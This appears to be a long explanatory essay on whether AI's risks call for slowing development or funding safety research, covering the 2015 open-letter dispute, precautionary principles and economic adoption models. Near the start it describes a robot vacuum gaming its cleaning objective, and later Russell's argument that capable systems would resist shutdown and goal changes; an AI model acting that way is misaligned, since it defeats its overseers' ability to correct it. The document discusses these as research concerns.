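# Whether the risk of a technology is a reason to slow it or to fund research on its risks

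## The two answers to a dangerous technology, and the dispute over AI in 2015

When a technology can do both great good and great harm, the people who build, fund or govern it can slow its development, or let development continue and pay for research that makes the technology safer. People faced the same choice with nuclear power and other earlier technologies. Since 2015 the debate has been mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and several researchers who once asked only for safety research now ask for slower development.

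A government or company can also carry on as before, because it judges the danger small or expects engineers to deal with problems as they turn up. A government can cut its research funding, or ban a technology or a single use of it with no plan to lift the ban. A *pause* temporarily stops a defined kind of development, such as training more powerful AI models. A *moratorium* is a pause that the parties agree on or a government imposes, usually with conditions for lifting it. Under *pacing*, a milder option, the technology keeps getting more powerful, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. A funder can also leave the speed of development alone and support *risk research*, which aims to find, measure or reduce the harm a technology could do.

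According to the argument for research, a technology's risks are a reason to do more research on them, not a reason for cuts, bans or delay. According to the argument for slowing, some risks are a reason to delay development, because risk research cannot catch up otherwise.

AI developers usually build models, which are programs that get their abilities from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules that programmers write. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Capability research aims to make models more powerful or more useful. Safety research is the AI field's name for risk research, and much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example of how alignment can fail. The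 designers of a robot vacuum cleaner want a clean floor, but the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again.

### Who pays for the work

How much a cut in public funding slows a technology depends on the state's share of total spending. If the state pays a share *s* and cuts its own part by a fraction *c*, total spending falls by *s* × *c*, provided nobody else fills the gap. If the state pays 80%, halving the public budget reduces total spending by 40%, but if it pays 1%, even abolishing the public budget reduces total spending by only 1%.

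Frontier AI today is close to the 1% case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by a Stanford University institute, the United States put about $20.4 billion of public money into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. US private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. At that average, public money would make up about 0.6% of the combined total for 2025. Even at five times the average, its share would be under 3%. Neither figure is a clean measure of research, since contracts can cover purchases and private investment pays for much besides research, but correcting for this probably would not close so wide a gap. Stanford HAI also credits industry with over 90% of notable models. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI would therefore have to act on companies, by law or by agreement,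 because its own research budget would give it very little influence over the pace.

The position in 2015 was less lopsided. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by a subcommittee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council, puts federal spending on unclassified AI research and development at about $1.1 billion for 2015. The subcommittee already expected the private sector to be the main source of progress, but it thought firms spend too little on basic research because each firm pays the full cost of its work while everyone shares the benefits. Researchers told officials that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to a mature industry. They also remembered the "AI winter", a period of low interest and funding. A cut in public funds in 2015 could therefore still have hurt the field, though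 much of the damage would have appeared years later. People who wanted more AI had some reason to worry about the field's reputation with legislators.

### The open letter and Musk's donation

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, published an open letter. Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* as a call for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is short and mild. The signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, that research should help people reap such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and that useful research directions already existed. They did not mention extinction or catastrophe, or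 ask anyone to slow down.

The letter's request was modest enough that people who otherwise disagreed could support it, and more than 8,000 signed. The signers included the three co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to the dangers of very advanced AI, also signed. So did Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who soon afterwards publicly criticized the alarm about AI. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how large a person thought the risk was.

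The details were in the accompanying paper by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, Daniel Dewey of Oxford, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. They divided the technical work into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Validity concerns systems that meet their formal requirements and still behave badly, as the vacuum cleaner does. Security means keeping unauthorized people from manipulating a system. Control means letting people correct a system once it is running.

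Russell and his two colleagues explain why more capable systems are harder to control. If a system picks whatever actions best complete its task, avoiding being switched off becomes a natural subgoal even if nobody builds in a wish to survive, because switching it off would leave the task undone. Resisting changes to its goals becomes a subgoal for the same reason. The three wanted research on designs that would not behave this way, alongside work on nearer problems such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability for self-driving cars.

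Russell and colleagues compare spending on this research before such systems exist to buying home insurance. They argue that a modest investment is justified if the chance that researchers build human-level AI in the foreseeable future is more than negligible. In a hypothetical example, a $400,000 house with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year carries an expected loss of $400 a year, so a premium of about that size is sensible even though the house will almost certainly not burn down.

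The comparison with insurance supports a small outlay well but a large one less well, because the bigger the premium, the more the buyer needs to know about the odds, and holding back a whole technology is a far bigger premium than a research grant. The comparison is also inexact, because insurance pays out after a fire, whatever the cause, whereas safety research helps only if it prevents the fire. Funding that research is more like paying to develop a sprinkler system that nobody has yet got to work.

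The first large donation came within days. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reported on 15 January that Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, would give $10 million to a research programme under the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave the researchers' letter as the reason. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute used the donation to fund 37 projects, with extra money from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. One project, at $136,000, was to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", and a further $1.5 million was to go to a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. The whole donation was less than 1% of what the US government spent on AI research that year, but it was large for a field as small as safety research. A donor or a ministry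 with too little money to affect the pace of capability research may therefore have plenty to affect the amount of safety research.

### The Luddite award

The opposition came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed innovation. At the end of June 2015 its president, Robert Atkinson, hosted a public discussion among several AI researchers, who disagreed less than the later quarrel would suggest. FedScoop's news report on the event, *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, describes how Nate Soares, the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for safety research. He said that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year were going into capabilities, and very little time into making machines conform with human goals. But he added that "the call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI'".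 Russell compared AI with climate change and nuclear weapons, where the damage becomes irreversible past some tipping point. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University answered that every technology, even a hair dryer, has some danger, and regretted the idea of limiting innovation.

ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the think tank's own account of the event, reports that Veloso nonetheless wanted more research money to build protections into future AI, and that Atkinson also agreed that work on safety precautions should already be happening. Atkinson objected to "doomsday scenarios", which could cut off research funding or set off a backlash that would halt progress.

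Two remarks in Medill's *Super Intelligent Computers Threat or Treasure* (2015), a report from Northwestern University's journalism school, complicate the division between the two answers. Russell, the most worried of the professors, still wanted the government to keep funding AI research, and to redirect it if it seemed to be heading toward a bad outcome. Atkinson, in the reporter's paraphrase, thought society should give up a benefit, however important, if the risk is too high. If the paraphrase is right, the fiercest opponent of the alarm accepted the principle behind the argument for slowing and disputed only whether it applied to AI.

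Six months later, on 21 December, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after Ned Ludd, who by tradition led English workers in destroying mechanized looms in the early 19th century. The nominees included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that restricted licence-plate readers, and opponents of genetically modified food. Atkinson, quoted in Gizmodo, argued that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away, so worry about it was premature, and that the campaign against AI could dry up research funding "other than money for how to control, rather than enable AI". The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) explains the threat to funding with a question about which legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human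 race. On this argument, frightening talk makes it embarrassing to vote for AI funding, the votes fail, and the economy loses the growth that AI would have brought.

Atkinson feared that AI would lose all its research funding except the money for safety research on how to control it.

Three days later, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation". They argued that the word "Luddite" had lost its meaning if it covered the thousands of AI researchers who had signed, or Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing and control theory who had both warned about superhuman machines. They also argued that researchers should start early on the hardest questions, even if nobody needed the answers for decades, because finding them might take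 that long. In response to the funding argument, they said that local failures of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could reduce public confidence in AI, which might slow research down.

They were a little unfair in taking ITIF to hold that research on long-term safety was unnecessary, since Atkinson had said in June that such work should be under way. They had a much better case than ITIF on funding. They noted that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years of debate, including a $1 billion commitment to OpenAI, a new research organization that Musk had helped to found. That was private money, and Atkinson was thinking of legislators, but preliminary estimates of federal funding for 2016 also showed a rise, to $1.2 billion. Public funding might have grown faster without the warnings, but it did not dry up, and private investment has since grown so large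 that the fear of losing funding looks odd.

In January, ITIF (2016) announced that the AI alarmists had won the award with 27% of the public vote. Atkinson now said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and called it ironic that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in AI research, including research on AI safety.

Atkinson (2016) made the fuller case that June in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Atkinson argued that policymakers should follow an "innovation principle" instead of the precautionary principle, under which they would hold a technology back while its safety is in doubt. They should assume that AI will be fundamentally good, accept that it will bring some risks "as every new technology does", and deal with those risks if and when they arise. Atkinson claimed that slower development would do serious harm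 by slowing growth in incomes and progress in health care and the environment. Atkinson also thought that human-level machines were unlikely ever to exist, and that if they did, people would keep control of them because nobody would build them unless they were largely safe.

Yet the report also recommends a significant increase in research funding to make AI more powerful and "safer, more secure, and more transparent". This fits poorly with its advice to deal with risks when they arise, because safety research is most useful before the trouble starts, and someone has to decide in advance which troubles to study. Perhaps Atkinson had ordinary faults in mind, such as errors and security holes, and thought of superintelligence as a separate and less serious subject. The report predicted that we would be lucky to get machines smart enough to make a sandwich, partly because gains in the processing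 power of chips were slowing. That prediction has held up poorly. Stanford HAI reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, or roughly 36 times in three years.

Atkinson objected mainly to how people talked about AI. His objection could have been correct even if AI were as dangerous as Hawking feared, since true warnings can also reduce a field's funding. Russell, Tegmark and Soares argued that the risk is a reason to do more safety research, and Atkinson partly agreed. Nobody in the exchange defended the further claim that the risk is a reason to slow down AI as a whole. Russell and Tegmark, who both later supported a pause, explicitly disavowed it. "Luddite" fits only people who want to hold a technology back, so ITIF was attacking its opponents for a position they had not taken.

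Russell and Tegmark made one exception, supporting a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They compared AI researchers who favoured the ban with the biologists and chemists who had backed bans on biological and chemical weapons, and observed that both sciences went on to flourish. They saw no conflict between banning one application and wanting the field to advance.

### Nuclear engineers and electricity

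The dispute continued after the award. In 2016 Etzioni published a survey of AI researchers under a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. An earlier survey by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or worse for humanity. An insurer would consider a 15% risk far from negligible, although the survey measures opinion in a field with a poor record of forecasting. Dafoe and Russell saw the danger in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than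 the people who set its objectives.

Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and fewer car accidents. Dafoe and Russell called this nonsense and compared it to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity.

By October 2019, Russell had made the comparison the centre of a longer argument. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book *Human Compatible*, Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". Russell argued that the complaint about forgotten benefits was backwards, because nobody would be developing AI, and there would be no risk to discuss, if it had no potential benefits, and because "there will be no benefits" if people fail to mitigate the risks.

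Nuclear power is Russell's evidence for the second point. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, several countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to do so. From 1991 to 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. This shows that accidents can shrink a technology's benefits, but it is less clear by how much, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of Chernobyl from that of construction costs or weaker demand for new plants. The reactors already in operation mostly kept producing electricity, so "no benefits" is too strong for the nuclear case. It would be literally true only of a catastrophe that left nobody to enjoy the benefits, which is the kind Russell fears from AI.

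In 2019 Russell used the nuclear comparison to defend safety research and a redesign of AI's foundations, but the same reasoning also weakens one argument against slowing down. Advocates of speed count the benefits lost through delay. If unmitigated risk would destroy those benefits anyway, part of that loss is imaginary, because a hasty developer would never have gained them.

Russell answered the objection that superintelligence is too distant to worry about by comparing it to an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to begin depends on both the time until the harm and the time it takes to prepare a solution, and Atkinson's "century" was an estimate of only the first. If a solution takes 20 years and the harm is 100 years off, there is no hurry. If the solution takes 80 years and the harm may come in 30, research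 that starts today could finish 50 years too late unless someone speeds it up or postpones the harm. The asteroid's arrival date is fixed, but people decide when to build an AI system, so in principle they could also postpone the harm from AI.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

Nobody in 2015 laid the argument for research out in full, but its parts are all there in what the participants said. It runs:

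1. Every technology has risks, so the fact that a technology is risky does not by itself tell against developing it.
2. Research can shrink the risks.
3. Research can shrink them in time, before the serious harm occurs.
4. Slowing the technology would cost more than it would save.
5. Therefore the risks call for more risk research, and not for cuts, bans or delay.

Veloso and Atkinson asserted the first premise. The signatories of the open letter assumed the second when they described research directions that people could pursue immediately. Russell and Tegmark relied on the third, since they wanted research to start early so that the answers would be ready when they were needed. The fourth is Atkinson's, and it is based on an estimate of the growth and medical progress that delay would postpone.

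The argument for slowing runs:

1. The harm may be irreversible, so that nobody gets to learn from the first disaster and try again.
2. Safety work lags behind capability research, and at the present pace it will not be ready when the danger arrives.
3. Time can be turned into safety: a delay would let safety work catch up.
4. Restraint is achievable, meaning that enough developers would hold back for long enough to make a difference.
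5. Therefore developers should slow down, or governments should make them, until safety work has caught up.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, but their premises conflict on fewer points than one might expect. Both depend on safety research being able to succeed. A pause gives researchers time, but that time is of little use if their research can't succeed, except perhaps for writing laws or building institutions. Someone who thinks safety research is hopeless has a reason to want a permanent ban, but hardly any reason to want a pause.

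The direct contradiction is between "in time" and "lags behind". Both claims compare two speeds, so a person can change sides as evidence comes in without changing their values. The premise about the tradeoffs of slowing, by contrast, depends on several of the others. What slowing saves depends on whether the harm is irreversible, how much safety a year of delay can add, and whether the delay would hold. If half the developers ignore a pause, the others may give up progress for little benefit.

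In June 2015, Russell and Soares each stated one of the premises for slowing AI. Russell spoke of a tipping point beyond which the damage is irreversible, and Soares said that safety work was far behind. Neither asked for a slower pace. Their estimates of the time available may explain part of this. According to ITIF, the panelists' guesses for the arrival of superhuman AI ran from 5 to 150 years, and over most of that range a research programme that began at once had decades to succeed. The closest precedent for restraint in the exchange came from Russell and Tegmark's remark about biological and chemical weapons, but in that case governments had given up particular weapons while the sciences behind them continued.

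## Whether it matters that every technology has risks

Manuela Veloso's hair dryer example illustrates well the first claim in the argument for research, that risk alone is not a reason to oppose a technology. If the fact that AI is risky were enough reason for governments to restrict it, they should also restrict hair dryers, ladders and aspirin. An argument for singling out AI needs some further fact about it.

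Every technology has risks, but not all risks deserve the same response. A company can sell a new hair dryer and recall it if it overheats, but it cannot start a nuclear reactor without a licence. Risks differ in how likely the harm is, how large it would be, who would bear it and whether it could be remedied. Much of the dispute about slowing AI is over whether its harms could be remedied.

### Learning by trial and error

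In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for going ahead with risky technologies. He argued that taking risks makes life safer over time and that avoiding change is itself very risky. A society can rely on anticipation, preventing harm before it happens, or on resilience, learning from its errors and coming back in better shape. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better.

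Before anyone uses a new product, its makers can only guess how it will fail, and they may guard against failures that never happen while missing the one that does. Once people use the product, the makers can see the real fault. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a reference site on political writers, Wildavsky observed that most improvements in medicine, public health and manufacturing came from trial and error, which rules requiring today's "safest" practice hinder. He also warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

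Wildavsky also argued that safety rules can cause deaths by making people poorer, because richer people buy healthier food, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. He wanted every such rule to save more people than it kills. *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, recounts this argument with approval.

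Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to a scientific magazine, in April 1979, within days of the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. He denied that the accident had refuted him and wrote that mistakes and accidents show that risk is part of life. Three Mile Island was also the kind of error his argument allows for, because the accident wrecked only one reactor and the people who ran the others could still change how they worked.

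Wildavsky recognized an exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it, trace it to its cause and can still correct it. Atkinson's advice to deal with AI's risks if and when they arise is reasonable for faults that meet these conditions, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. It is useless for a fault that nobody survives, and not much better for one that people notice only when they can no longer correct it.

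### Precaution, strong and weak

Atkinson rejected the precautionary principle because it would slow innovation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected its strong form because it forbids every course of action. As *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes it, the strong form puts the burden of proof on anyone who creates a potential risk, and requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", since every course, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

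The strong principle would require a government to halt AI, because AI might cause a catastrophe, and also to forbid the halt, because some disease might go uncured without AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) extends the point to regulation in general, treating each rule, like each technology, as having both opportunities and risks.

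This objection applies to any rule that counts the dangers on only one side, so it doesn't favour the developers. An official who assumes that a new technology is good until someone proves otherwise ignores the risks of going ahead, just as the strong precautionary principle, in practice, leaves out the risks of holding back.

Defenders of precaution can reply by narrowing the principle. Sunstein himself distinguished a weak version in an earlier Cato Institute article, *Paralyzing Principle*, which covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and does not shift the burden of proof. Under this version, a government would leave hair dryers to trial and error and keep precaution for the few technologies whose failure could be catastrophic or permanent.

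Irreversibility alone isn't enough to support this reply, because irreversible losses are common. They include the death of a patient waiting for a delayed drug. The narrow principle is useful mainly because of scale, since a society can survive the loss of some of its members and learn from it, which is impossible if everyone dies. Even the narrow principle doesn't settle the question if delay could also be catastrophic, for instance because the technology might have stopped a deadly pandemic. Someone then has to compare the probabilities of catastrophe with and without the delay.

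### When an error is final

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about technologies for which trial and error would fail. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that people have never drawn one to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that people cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

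Two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons show how small the difference can be between an error people can learn from and one that nobody survives. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test confirmed this in 1945.

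In 1954, American scientists calculated that a new bomb, Castle Bravo, would yield 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two main isotopes of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists learned about lithium from the mistake, but if Teller's colleagues had been as wrong about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

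Oppenheimer's calculations were the kind of risk research that the argument for research recommends, and he did them in good time without stopping the project. Bostrom then imagines that the calculations had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. He supposes that the project's leaders would have thought it greatly desirable for humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would not be deterred by a 1% risk of destroying the world. Any one government acting alone would therefore have had a much weaker case for delay than humanity as a whole.

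Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim to know that it contains one. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and worries about relying too much on governance as the remedy. The record of thousands of years of invention without a black ball gives sceptics less support than it seems to, because any civilization that survives to check its records will find the same thing.

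Even so, Bostrom calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising". Invention would have to nearly stop everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He would hold back particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He would also speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach known as differential technology development. He can therefore accept that every technology has risks and still choose a few to restrain. This requires some clue to how dangerous a technology is before anyone invents it. In his comparison of invention to drawing coloured balls from an urn, he represents such clues by giving the balls different textures, which are correlated with their colours.

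### What it is worth to wait and find out

If such clues exist, economists can calculate the value of looking for them before an irreversible step. *Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The idea goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to work by Claude Henry in the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wilderness that a developer could build on but nobody could restore. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone for now has extra value, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn will build too readily. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome.

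The OECD calls this extra amount "quasi-option value" and says it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Suppose a technology is worth 100 if it is harmless, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case building it causes an irreversible loss of 500. Building it now is worth 90% of 100 minus 10% of 500, or 90 − 50 = 40.

Suppose the developers wait a year instead, which reduces the benefit from 100 to 95. If research during that year is certain to reveal any danger, they will build the technology only if it is harmless, and waiting is worth 90% of 95, or 85.5. If nobody does any research, they will know no more when they build, and waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5, which is less than the 40 from building at once.

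Real research falls in between. If it has a chance *d* of detecting a danger that exists, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50*d*, which is more than 40 when *d* is above 9%. So even quite poor research can justify the wait, provided the developers act on what it finds.

The answer changes if the developers could withdraw the technology after the harm appears and so limit the loss to 20. Building now is then worth 90 − 2 = 88, and even perfect research isn't worth a year's delay.

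| Choice | Loss of 500, irreversible | Loss of 20 after withdrawal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | 40 | 88 |
| Wait a year, with research certain to find any danger | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wait a year, with no research | 35.5 | 83.5 |

The right-hand column describes the conditions Wildavsky assumes, in which trying the technology and fixing what goes wrong works better than studying it first, while the left-hand column is closer to what Bostrom assumes.

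More generally, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the technology is dangerous, times the chance that research would detect the danger, times the loss it would cause, is larger than the expected loss from the delay. If the chance of danger is 1% instead of 10%, research has to detect a danger 99% of the time to justify the wait. If the loss is also a hundred times larger, a detection rate of about 1% is enough. People who disagree about whether to delay AI may agree on this calculation but use different numbers.

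The detection rate needed to justify waiting also depends on false alarms. It rises from 9% to about 26% if research wrongly finds a harmless technology dangerous one time in ten. Using a method that raises alarms at random is worse than doing no research.

When a technology could cause irreversible harm, research on the danger has to come before the step that could cause it. If developers go ahead while others study the danger, the findings may come too late to prevent the harm. Slowing development is worthwhile in such cases only if it lets the research be done in time.

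### Models of gradual adoption

A single decision to build or wait is a crude model of how a technology spreads through an economy over decades. Several economists have modelled this spread, assuming that people gradually learn whether a technology is harmful. Their conclusions about speed depend heavily on how people learn this. Models in which time makes the technology safer work differently.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, it does damage in proportion to the technology's capability in every sector that has switched, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A planner should move a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the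 expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

Each year without a disaster makes the planner a little more confident that none is coming, so adoption should start with the least dangerous sectors and go slowly at first, then speed up. In one numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that there is a 20% chance of a disaster ahead and that, if there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average. The planner's estimate of that chance then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. They also assume that half the sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%.

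If the new technology grows at 3.8%, its adoption should take almost 60 years. In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the danger it poses also grows faster and because, when future gains are very large, a short delay gives up little of their total value. The finding applies only when the damage exceeds the technology's benefits. In sectors where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

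The 60-year figure also depends a good deal on the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future gains and losses. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4%. If damage grows at 3.8% a year, a permanent loss counts for 500 times its first-year amount, compared with about 71 times if damage grows at 2.6%. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are and call for caution in interpreting their results, so the direction of the result is more useful than the number of years.

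In the model behind the recommendation to go slowly, people learn about the danger just as fast when nobody uses the technology as when everyone does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also model the adoption of a technology that already exists. If the danger comes from building a very capable AI system at all, even in a laboratory, slow adoption by schools and banks does little to contain it.

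In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning and reaches a different conclusion. His model assumes that people can discover that a technology is harmful only by using it, and that the more people use it, the more likely they are to find out. He calls this learning by doing, in contrast to the "lab learning" that Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

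Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 5 in each, and that the planner gives the second period nine-tenths the weight of the first. If using AI would not reveal whether it is harmful, the planner should refuse it, since the expected result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 per period. If full use in the first period would reveal this and the planner could then withdraw, AI is worth trying. The expected loss in the first period is still 0.5, but there is a 70% chance that the planner can continue safely, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, for an expected net gain of 0.13. If the planner could not withdraw, the expected loss over both periods would be 0.95.

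Gans examines how the chance to learn changes the best initial rate of adoption under different combinations of assumptions. A planner counts as an optimist if they already expect the benefits to exceed the harm, and as a pessimist otherwise.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
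| In the laboratory, over time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The table weakens the case for always waiting until people understand AI's harms, because people would learn little about some of them by waiting. Gans thinks laboratory study works well for products that behave much the same in use as in tests, such as drugs or building materials. It works less well where the effect depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions use it.

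Gans's argument is most convincing for the harms it was written about, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. Even for those harms, learning through use can be slow. In a commentary for Business & Finance, Gans recalls Thomas Midgley, who invented a lead additive for petrol and the refrigerant Freon. The additive caused lead poisoning and Freon damaged the ozone layer. Governments banned both, but decades after people had started using them. If a harm is catastrophic and irreversible, learning about it through full-scale use means suffering it, and a small trial can help only if the danger shows up at small scale.

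*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a developer that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. The developer chooses how far to scale and can never scale back down. It may know more than the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks than society as a whole because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer wants or what it will learn.

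Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a speed limit that adapts to new information. At each date, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the developer to go faster. The developer is free to go more slowly. If it does, it has probably learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping, and whatever slows a keen developer should also slow a more cautious society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, and that among the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it later.

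The proof assumes that scaling is irreversible and that the developer is the more reckless of the two. If the firm were more cautious than the public interest required, limiting its speed would not help. The regulator must also be able to observe how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not calculate where the limit for AI should lie. They think the 2023 open letter asking for a pause on training the most powerful models looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal from continued scaling.

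*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, gives a reason to be careful with that kind of evidence. It describes a trap called "weak optimism". If a technology's harms are rare and extreme, each year without a disaster makes the developer slightly more confident, and always just confident enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. Without a firm limit, the eventual losses can be arbitrarily large. The paper proposes a cap that the regulator adjusts only when its own beliefs about the danger change, regardless of what the developer believes. To raise such a cap safely, a government needs its own experts and access to research that can distinguish a safe technology from a dangerous one that has not failed yet.

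## Whether safety research can keep pace with AI without a slowdown

No government or company can yet reliably tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one that has not failed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) notes that tests of frontier models sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because a model that does not show an ability in a test may show it in a slightly different setting. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both helped to develop the methods behind today's AI, wrote the paper with Stuart Russell and others.

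The argument for research assumes that researchers will close such gaps before serious harm occurs, even if capability research continues at full speed. Their success depends on how much effort goes into safety and how much of the work takes time regardless of funding.

### The size of the effort

Nobody keeps complete records of safety research, and the available figures measure different things. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. The number of papers is a poor measure of effort because a short student paper counts as much as the result of a large project.

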